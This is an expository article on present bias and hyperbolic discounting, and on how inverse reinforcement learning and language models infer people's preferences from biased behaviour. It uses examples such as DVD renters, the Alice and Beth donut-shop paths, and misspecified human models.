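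The evidence for this is thin. A gap between 17 and 12 people could easily arise by chance. Cofone puts more weight on the 61% who waited when choosing at once carried a penalty, but those people also earned an extra dollar by waiting, which was reason enough to do it. The experiment also offered little temptation. The vouchers went out a week after the email, so even people who decided later were mostly choosing between future rewards.

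The test also reveals little about naive people, who see no reason to pay for either option. When few people buy a commitment device, it may be because they aren't tempted or because they don't expect to be. Some may want both commitment and flexibility, like a smoker who would hand over the cigarettes but wants to be able to get them back in an emergency.

Other evidence suggests that at least some people do try to restrict their own future choices. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) describes an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered former clients a savings account with a built-in commitment. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to open one. The paper also cites a study of 30 pairs of supermarket goods, which found steeper bulk discounts on tempting products than on virtuous ones. That makes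 sense if shoppers buy small packs of biscuits to ration themselves and need a bigger incentive to buy large ones.

Gym contracts are harder to interpret. Many members pay a flat fee when paying per visit would cost them less. A naive member might do this because he overestimates how often he will go, and a sophisticated one because she wants each extra visit to be free.

Risk and temptation may also interact. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks across two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. Experiments in which a choice may never take effect could therefore understate how strongly an immediate reward tempts people.

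### Highbrow films left on the shelf

Milkman and colleagues compared people's plans with what they did later, outside the laboratory. They studied customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Each customer kept a ranked list of films to receive. For a flat monthly fee, they could have three at home at a time and keep them as long as they liked. Customers therefore ranked films to watch in the future, but picked a disc to watch that evening. Present-biased customers would be expected to order worthy films and then put off watching them.

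To measure worthiness, Milkman and colleagues asked 145 volunteers to rate how much they felt one should watch a film, for its long-term benefits, and how much one wants to watch it, for its short-term appeal. The ratings covered 500 of Quickflix's films. The researchers then used genre, age and other features to estimate the difference between the two scores for all 17,258 films in the catalogue. The worthiest was *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in New Guinea.

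Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 DVDs. A given customer tended to keep worthier films longer. According to the fitted model, a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half (17%) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had ordered one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first in 13.3% of pairs when the first was worthier, and in 11.3% when the second was worthier. Changes of mood and plan unrelated to temptation should have affected both kinds of pair about equally. The two-point gap is small, but it probably understates the effect, because in some pairs the customer had already watched the first film before the second arrived.

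The records include when customers returned films, but not when they watched them. Customers might also have had a good reason to keep a documentary, such as saving it for an evening when they were in the right mood. Milkman and colleagues reply that experience should not have changed the habit if so, yet the effect was more than a third smaller among customers who had rented one standard deviation more films. In a separate survey of 121 people who had rented DVDs, 64.5% said they had returned a worthy film late because the other one was more appealing when they chose what to watch. Another 31.4% said they had been saving it for the right mood.

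These replies offer some support for present bias, but customers may instead learn with experience how rarely they are in the mood for a documentary. Nearly a third of the people surveyed gave that kind of reason. Present bias is still the better explanation of the overall pattern, partly because laboratory studies have found that people choose more lowbrow films for tonight than for a later date.

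### How strong present bias is

Researchers can estimate β in laboratory experiments. In a common method, the convex time budget, people divide money or work between two dates, with interest for waiting. Researchers compare how people divide it when the earlier date is today and when both dates are in the future. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) drew on 86 studies. The last column of the table shows how much more weight people give the present than they would if β were 1.

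| Meta-analysis | What people chose between | Average β | Extra weight on the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.98–0.99 | 1–2% |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.88–0.91 | 10–14% |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.94 | 7% |
| Cheung and colleagues | Non-monetary rewards | 0.75 | 33% |

Both meta-analyses find less present bias for money than for other things. One likely reason is that people enjoy money when they spend it, which may be long after they receive it. A person who gets $100 today may not spend it for weeks, but a tedious task is unpleasant as soon as it begins. Cheung and colleagues find that the bias is stronger for effort than for money, and strongest for things people consume.

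The exact figures are less certain. Imai and colleagues found signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias. One correction for this raised their estimate for effort to 0.99, which would leave almost no bias, while others put it between 0.90 and 0.93. They had only 24 estimates for effort, from nine studies. For non-monetary rewards, Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting, and their 95% confidence interval is 0.64 to 0.86.

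These averages are much milder than the β of 0.5 in the gym example. With a β of 0.94 and no other discounting, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103, so the person waits for it. With a β of 0.75, the later benefit of exercise is worth 22.5 in the changing room, so she accepts the cost of 16 and works out. She would skip the workout only if the benefit, before discounting, were below about 21.3. Average present bias therefore reverses plans that were fairly close calls and leaves most others unchanged. A smoker who breaks the same firm resolution every day must either have a much stronger bias than average or be influenced by something besides discounting, such as a craving.

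People differ in how strongly they favor immediate rewards. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2022), 697 Chinese high school students divided money and food between two dates. When they decided on the earlier date itself, they took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on that date than when they decided in advance. Students with a stronger present bias for money tended to have a stronger present bias for food, though the correlation was moderate. The measures based on money also helped predict smoking, drinking and school results.

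Among the DVD renters, 55% of the customers with enough data kept worthier films longer, and 45% did the opposite. The 45% may still have had a present bias, because with about 26 rentals per customer, chance alone could reverse many individual results. A few months of one person's choices may therefore be weak evidence of how biased that person is.

People also seem to be partly aware of their own bias. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked people online how many tasks they would do and had them predict their later choices. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and had predicted a drop of 10%. On average, they were closer to the sophisticated agent than to the naive one, but they still expected to do more than they did. Partial awareness may help explain the weak demand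 for commitment devices, since someone who expects only a small lapse may not think it worth a dollar to prevent.

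## Inferring preferences from someone who gives in to temptation

An AI can allow for these reversals by building them into its model of how a person plans. The method goes back to a paper by Evans and colleagues, posted in 2015 and published at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2016. They modeled how a person with hyperbolic discounting would act given any set of preferences, then worked backwards from the person's actions to her preferences. Their program also allows for false beliefs. When someone ends up in a donut shop, it estimates how likely it is that she likes donuts best, gave in to temptation, or didn't know what else was open.

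### Simulating one's own next choice

The model is noisy rationality with one addition. The expected utility of an action, EU, now also depends on a delay d, the number of steps between the moment the person is judging from and the moment of the action:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

C gives the probability that the person takes action a in state s, which includes her location and surroundings. U(s, a) is the action's value when she takes it, s′ is the state it leads to, and a′ is the action she expects to take there. Each step into the future adds one to d, and a reward d steps away gets the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kd).

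To plan ahead, the person has to simulate her next choice, a′, using some delay. A naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d + 1), so she imagines her later self weighing rewards from a distance, as she does now. A sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0), so she imagines her later self weighing them as she really will on arrival. The two agents are otherwise identical, and both act with d = 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts her own behaviour correctly. A resolute agent, which Evans and colleagues leave out, would have to keep increasing d even when she acts.

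### Two routes to lunch

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of streets that contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, sets off along the shortest route to the café, but it takes her past a donut shop and she goes in. This is odd whichever food she likes better, because the other donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the temptation and eats at the café.

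Each restaurant has two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later. The donut shop is nearer than the café, and that alone can produce a preference reversal. But two utilities are needed to describe a donut that is delicious at first and regretted soon after, and such a donut would be tempting even if the café were next door. Evans and colleagues measure what the person prefers by the undiscounted sum of the two utilities, which is a normative assumption.

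Suppose, using made-up numbers, that k = 1, a donut is worth 12 on arrival and −6 a step later, and a café meal is worth 4 on arrival and 12 a step later. The donut is then worth 6 in total and the café meal 16. "The corner" is where Alice must choose between the donut shop and the last stretch to the café.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Steps from the corner | Value at the corner |
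|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut shop on the short route | 5 | 1.14 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Other donut shop | 4 | 1.40 | – | – |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 1.83 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Café by the long route | 9 | 1.49 | – | – |

At the start, the café by the short route looks best to Alice. At the corner, the donut is worth 4.0 to her and the café 3.4, so she goes in for the donut. Beth works out in advance that she would do the same. She takes the long route because the café meal it leads to is worth 1.49 to her, compared with 1.14 for the donut she would end up with on the short route.

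If the long route were closed, Beth would go straight to the nearer donut shop, because 1.40 is more than 1.14. She would then look exactly like someone who likes donuts best.

### Inferring wants and weaknesses together

The program does not know the person's utilities U, her beliefs p about which places are open, her discount rate k, the reliability of her choices α, or her type Y, which says whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated. It infers all of them at once:

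P(U, p, k, α, Y | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, k, α, Y) × P(U, p, k, α, Y)

The prior treats the unknowns as independent and every value within a fixed range as equally likely. The joint posterior gives a probability to each combination of values, so many of its conclusions are conditional. From Alice's walk, the program infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked on.

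Temptation explains the paths in the made-up example only if the numbers are fairly well balanced. With everything else fixed and no noise, the café's later benefit has to be between 8.1 and 15 to produce Alice's path and between 11 and 15 to produce Beth's. Below 11, Beth would settle for the nearer donut shop, and above 15, she could take the short route without giving in.

False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have been heading there without knowing this, then gone to the café as a second choice. Her walk suggests that she likes noodles if the program assumes she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if the program assumes she knew it was closed. *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT, develops the same models and also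 separates a person's actual preferences from the ones she would have if she were better informed.

In the last scene, the program's data are three lunches eaten by the same person. She eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and must treat the café trip as a random slip. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the café. Someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted will sometimes eat donuts, whereas someone who prefers donuts has little reason to take a long detour to avoid them. The detour is useful evidence, like the smoker's request that a friend hide the cigarettes.

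The probability rises above 0.59 if the prior gives less weight to very random choices, so it depends partly on what the researchers assumed. In their conference slides, Evans and colleagues hoped that such systems could eventually help people overcome their biases. But a probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1, which would justify asking the person what she wants but hardly justify steering her away from donuts.

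### Comparing the program with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check what they really want. Evans and colleagues instead ran three experiments comparing the program's inferences with people's. They assumed that people are good at inferring what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. The alternatives included a wish for variety and a simple liking for donuts or long walks. This shows that people recognise temptation when they have good evidence of what the person prefers, but not that they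 can infer the preference and the temptation together, which is the harder task the program was built for.

The second experiment came closer to that task. The judges had no information about the walker's tastes or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted these into four categories that the program could also score. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above time inconsistency for both the judges and the program. As an example of a false belief, one judge thought the walker had not known about the closer donut shop. For each path, the three most likely explanations were the same for the judges and the program, but with only four categories this just means that the least likely one was the same.

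In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the person preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, with a reported 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points (47% to 61%). That range includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the claim that most people infer a preference for the café. The true interval may be wider, because 7 points is about one standard error for 50 independent yes-or-no answers, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Still, roughly half the judges did not choose donuts, the answer they would have given by simply counting meals.

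Agreement between people and the program is also hard to interpret. The judges knew that donuts are a common temptation and that people often eat vegetables out of duty, while the program used only the path. Similar answers may therefore have come from different reasoning, and the judges may have been repeating a stereotype. Evans and colleagues recognised part of this problem, and their two priorities for further work were more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement.

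### From a street grid to larger worlds

More realistic settings are difficult because the program tries every combination of values on a grid. Ten possible values for each of six unknowns make a million hypothetical people, and the program has to work out how each would plan. The planning also gets harder as the world grows. Rawat and Rust explain that if d quantities describe a situation and each has N levels, there are Nᵈ situations. In the simplest solution method, the work in each round grows with the square of that number, so ten times as many situations take a hundred times as much work. Researchers often train a neural network to approximate the value of each situation instead, but no method avoids the problem in every case.

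Evans and colleagues also had to specify the bias in advance. Their program can conclude that a person is naive or sophisticated because they wrote both types into it. If the person goes into the donut shop because the smell sets off a craving, the program can only attribute the choice to discounting, noise, beliefs or a taste for donuts. Other researchers have since built other flaws into their models, such as the blind spots in Banerjee and colleagues' driving model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies the same kind of joint inference to chatbots playing cooperation games. Researchers can instead learn the bias from data, but this also requires assumptions.

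### Later algorithms for non-exponential discounters

Few researchers have studied hyperbolic discounting in IRL. Skalse and Abate (December 2024) list only three earlier works on it, including the one by Evans and colleagues. Another of the three, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022), extends both reinforcement learning and IRL to a broad class of discount functions in continuous time. Its method uses a neural network to approximate the value of each situation at each moment.

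Schultheis and colleagues treat discounting as caution about an unknown risk, as with the stranger's promised $110. In their formula, the expected risk after time t without disaster is α₀/(β₀ + t). With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 5 years, it falls from 0.4 per year at the start to 0.1 after 15 years.

In one of two simulated tasks, a person chooses between spending her income and investing it. She spends at first, then switches to investing when the future seems safe enough. At the moment she switches, the two options must be equally good for her. The IRL program therefore searches for the discount function that makes their values as close as possible at every observed switch. In both tasks, the search mostly favored the discount function that had generated the data.

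This program solves a different problem from the one Evans and colleagues posed, because it has to be given the reward function and infers only how the person discounts future rewards. Schultheis and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, although they planned experiments with people. Their investor also moves from impatience to patience, while someone who gives in to temptation does the opposite. The investor is a resolute agent, because she always does what she would have planned at the start.

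The choice between naive, sophisticated and resolute agents also affects how to train an artificial agent with hyperbolic discounting. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), an early attempt from 2019 went wrong because it overlooked the need for a policy that changes with time. That criticism is right for a resolute agent, which may need to know how much time has passed as well as its current situation. But Skalse and Abate prove that tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps always have a naive policy and a sophisticated policy that depend only on the current situation.

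Sophisticated agents raise another difficulty because each choice depends on choices the same person will make later with different priorities. Mathematicians treat this as a game between a person's successive selves and look for an equilibrium, in which each self makes its best choice given what later selves will do. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns such an equilibrium by trial and error, and describes earlier progress on the continuous-time version as very limited.

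### Fitting the models to real behaviour

Economists have fitted models of present bias to real data. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025; text dated 2020) cites studies of decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated bed nets. These studies rely on situations where people's future prospects change while the immediate payoff stays the same. For example, a shopper who expects the price of margarine to rise next week has a reason to stock up today, even though she likes margarine no more than before. How strongly she responds is a clue to how much weight she gives the future.

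Present bias is still hard to separate from ordinary impatience. In the β-δ formula, someone with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.96 gives rewards one and two weeks away weights of 0.72 and 0.69. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, the weights are 0.72 and 0.65. Both people give next week the same weight because βδ is the same, so only the weight they give the week after distinguishes them. Abbring and colleagues find that data of this kind can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately. They also report that the main identification claim in the mammogram study does not hold, though its model may be sound. They recommend looking for the reversals themselves, or for people's willingness to restrict their own later choices. Beth's detour is evidence of that willingness.

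Students who procrastinate are another source of data. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, recorded students' progress on a long task and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply tended to procrastinate more. *Now or later* fits a reinforcement learning model to the same task over a semester and finds that discounting, effort and the chance of completing the work all help to explain the delays. The discount factors inferred from the students' work also correlated with their answers about impulsivity and procrastination, and with their choices between sooner and later sums of money. These correlations are better evidence than the judges' opinions about Alice because they relate the inferred bias to separate measurements of the same people.

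But people can procrastinate without reversing their preferences. Someone who discounts exponentially may plan from the first day to leave the work until late. *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* simulates some students who discount exponentially, some who discount inconsistently, and some who wait. According to the Bernstein Network, a computational neuroscience organisation, the researcher Chebolu found several possible explanations for each pattern of delay among the New York students. Some students may have been unsure how long the work would take or whether it was worth doing.

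The closest recent work on full IRL with human data deals with short foresight instead of temptation. The two are related because looking only n steps ahead is equivalent to giving rewards full weight up to step n and none afterwards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their program learns one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates how much to rely on each planner in each situation. The table shows how often each program's most likely action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

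| Program | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improves the predictions, though a program that copies people without inferring what they want predicts better still. The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. The correlation between the rewards from standard IRL and those from the new program was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. When Kim and colleagues retrained the new program from a different random start, the correlation between the rewards from the two runs was about 0.80 for crossing and 0.87 for overtaking. The more realistic planner therefore changed the inferred preferences only slightly more than retraining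 did.

People's self-reported impulsivity was related to how their foresight changed near other vehicles, but the evidence is mixed. The relationship was clear only in the overtaking task, where the measure of foresight varied considerably between training runs.

Kim and colleagues had no separate record of what each participant wanted, so they could not test whether the inferred rewards were right. A better test would use people who had stated their plans beforehand, like the DVD renters with their ranked lists of films. A program could infer each customer's tastes from what they watched, allowing for temptation, and then try to predict the list. Even if the prediction were correct, we would not know whether the list shows what the customer really wants or only what they think they ought to watch.

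## What a wrong model of the person costs

Kim and colleagues' more realistic planner predicted drivers better but barely changed the rewards it inferred. The reverse case is more worrying, because two planners can predict someone's actions about equally well but lead to very different conclusions about what the person wants. Misspecification is a mismatch between the planner an AI assumes and the one a person has. Nobody has a complete account of how people decide, so some misspecification is unavoidable, and the practical question is how much damage it does.

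### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An AI that thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. A second AI that understands her goal could be right every day, but it can easily do worse if it misjudges her schedule. Suppose she is revising for an exam, and the second AI knows that she dislikes revision and wants to pass, but expects her to take Sundays off. If she revises every day, it will be wrong on about 14 Sundays and its accuracy will fall to 86%. A developer who keeps the more accurate AI will keep the first one, which might offer her more revision after the exam because it thinks she enjoys it.

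With more detailed records, the AI that understands the goal might do better, because it could also predict which chapters she revises and when she speeds up. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but they note that researchers once had similar hopes for language software built on grammar. That software predicted the next word less accurately than software that only tracked which words tend to follow which. The records may also leave out the most important day, because a web company can log every evening of study and still have no record of the exam.

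Their other example is about procrastination. A writer has nine days to finish a paper. The work is unpleasant, and finishing late is very slightly worse than finishing early. Someone without present bias would therefore write the paper on the first day or not at all. Now suppose, using made-up numbers, that the writer is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, that the work costs 1, and that the finished paper is worth 2.4 a day later. On each of the first eight days, the options look like this:

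Write today: −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2

Write tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3

On each of the first eight days, doing the work tomorrow looks better than doing it today, so the writer waits. The ninth day is the last, and the writer does the work then because a value of 0.2 is better than nothing.

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a case like this. After the writer had waited six days, a program that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to the writer than the effort of writing it. When the writer finished on the last day, the program's estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as very random behaviour. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring. An assistant using the first program might have cancelled the writer's reminders on day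 six.

### Biases as changes to one equation

To measure such errors across many biases, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′. r is the reward for that move, and γ is the discount factor. A perfectly rational person works out these values correctly and takes the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation.

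| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action (max) | Take better actions more often, but not always | Random error, as in noisy rationality |
| Chances (P) | Raise each chance to the power n, then rescale | Illusion of control if n is above 1 |
| Chances (P) | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward (r) | Shrink large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion if c is above 1 |
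| Adding the reward to later value | Replace the sum with a maximum | Caring about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting (γ) | Lower γ, or ignore everything after h steps | Short-sightedness |
| Discounting (γ) | Divide by a term that grows with later value | Hyperbolic discounting |

For example, if an action works 70% of the time and n = 2, the person acts as though the chance were 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

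Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers don't know a real person's reward function and so can't check an inference against it. They generated 20 random worlds, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three of the situations gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The AI watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An AI that gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score 4.16.

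When the AI treated biased people as noisily rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. An AI that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. In one small grid, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a bigger one further away. An AI that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the far reward can't be much better than the near one.

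The AI did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, it did better knowing the type of bias but not its strength than assuming noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a low discount factor for a limited number of planning steps, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

When the AI had the correct model of the person's bias and saw 30 steps, every type of bias except distorted rewards had at least one setting that revealed more than perfect rationality did. Chan and colleagues had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With each bias at its best setting, strong optimism revealed the most, followed by a belief that the world is more random than it is. Extreme settings often revealed less.

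A simulated driver who has to merge near two other cars shows why. The AI is trying to work out how much she cares about speed by comparing four candidate reward functions. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars however much she cares about speed, so the AI learns almost nothing about this from her driving. If she plans only three or five steps ahead, she still merges when she cares little about speed, but when she cares a lot she tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road. The last column of the table converts the log loss to a typical probability.

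| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. Watching the most short-sighted driver helps about as much as ruling out two of the four.

Random errors can be informative in the same way, as when the film viewer sometimes watched her second-favourite genre. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some two-option tasks, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it exactly.

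These gains depend on knowing how the person errs. An AI that doesn't know a driver is short-sighted might infer that she wants to drive off the road. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work in a simulator but would be unsafe on a motorway.

### Learning the bias from data

People have more biases than anyone can list, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An AI that explains everything by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

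An AI cannot infer both a person's planner and their reward function from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a plan. When some rewards are known, the program adjusts the network until its plans match the person's. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards on new maps until the plans match there too. When no rewards are known, the program first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

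The test used 12 kinds of simulated person moving around 14-by-14 grids. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, and the other six were the same kinds with random errors added. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six.

| Assumed or learned planner | People without random errors | People with random errors |
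|---|---|---|
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |

Across all 12 kinds of person, learning the bias when some rewards were known achieved 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for assuming noisy rationality and 67.0% for assuming optimal choices. The learned planner did better because it could adapt to each kind of person.

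The network was also the weak point because it only approximates planning. Its own mistakes cause some of the mismatch between its plans and a person's, and the program may distort the inferred rewards to compensate. For the optimal person, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%. Among people without random errors, learning the bias barely raised the score compared with assuming optimal choices, while using a network instead of an exact planner lowered it by about nine points. The exact planner did better even though it wrongly assumed that five of the six people chose optimally.

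Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation loses far more than learning the bias gains. This is right for people who make no random errors, but real people make them, and the exact planner did very badly with people who do. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for random errors, which might have beaten the network in both columns.

Their results also include an extreme case of the problem that Steinhardt and Evans described. One version of the network, which had not started out as an optimal planner, predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves on new maps, the best of eight methods, but the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 26% of the moves, the worst result, yet its inferred rewards earned 98%. Several moves are often equally good, so even knowing exactly what a person wants may not be enough to predict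 their next move.

### When small errors stay small

Noisy rationality describes a strongly biased person poorly, but even a nearly correct model can lead an AI to infer a badly wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for actions that can vary continuously. They measure a model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For any set of observations and any limit on this error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model's error is within the limit but the inferred reward function is badly wrong.

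Suppose someone can set a heating dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI sees a setting of 0.7312 and infers that the person likes a warm room. But people who like cold rooms might be unusually likely to choose settings very close to 0.7312. If that range is narrow enough, the habit hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the AI's model of them is almost perfect overall but badly wrong at the setting it saw.

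Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the proof starts from the observations and then invents a person to fit them. They also prove a more encouraging result, which holds when the probability of each action responds smoothly to what the person wants. More precisely, if θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some c above zero. This rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Under this condition,

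average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

For example, with c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the average squared error. The average covers only the situations the person gets into, so mistakes about situations that never arise don't count.

The earlier smoker example does not contradict this result, because noisy rationality is not a nearly correct model of someone who wants to abstain but usually gives in.

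Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for short-sightedness. If the person's discount factor is γ\* and the AI assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)]

This limit guarantees that the error vanishes as the AI's estimate improves, but it can be too high to be useful. For example, it is 640 with four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. The formula also covers only people who discount exponentially but too steeply, not people whose preferences reverse.

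The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In simulated grids and a game of landing a spacecraft, better models of the person generally led to better estimates of the reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game, in which the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model gradually shifted from near-optimal play towards the way these players played, the estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sudden failures.

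This is good evidence that careful modelling helps in a simple task. But the AI had to infer only one number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that enough data would identify it. They warn that developers who rely on the guarantee when its condition doesn't hold could get catastrophically wrong rewards without knowing it.

### Language models as the model of the person

A large language model has learned from large amounts of data on what people say and do, including their mistakes, so it might supply the realistic model of human planning that researchers have struggled to specify. Chat assistants already need something like this to infer what a user is trying to achieve.

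*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from 2024 in which language models were asked to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what the humans had chosen.

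They also tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's own ranking, because people also assume that others choose rationally. An AI can therefore agree closely with human judges and still misread the person whose choices they are judging. Evans and colleagues used human judges as the standard, and this result is another reason to be cautious about doing so.

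Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In a guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to get closest to a set fraction of the average, so a good guess depends on how far ahead the other players think. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated how strategic people are. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger and newer models were not consistently better at imitating how people handle online security, and that GPT-5's extended reasoning did not help.

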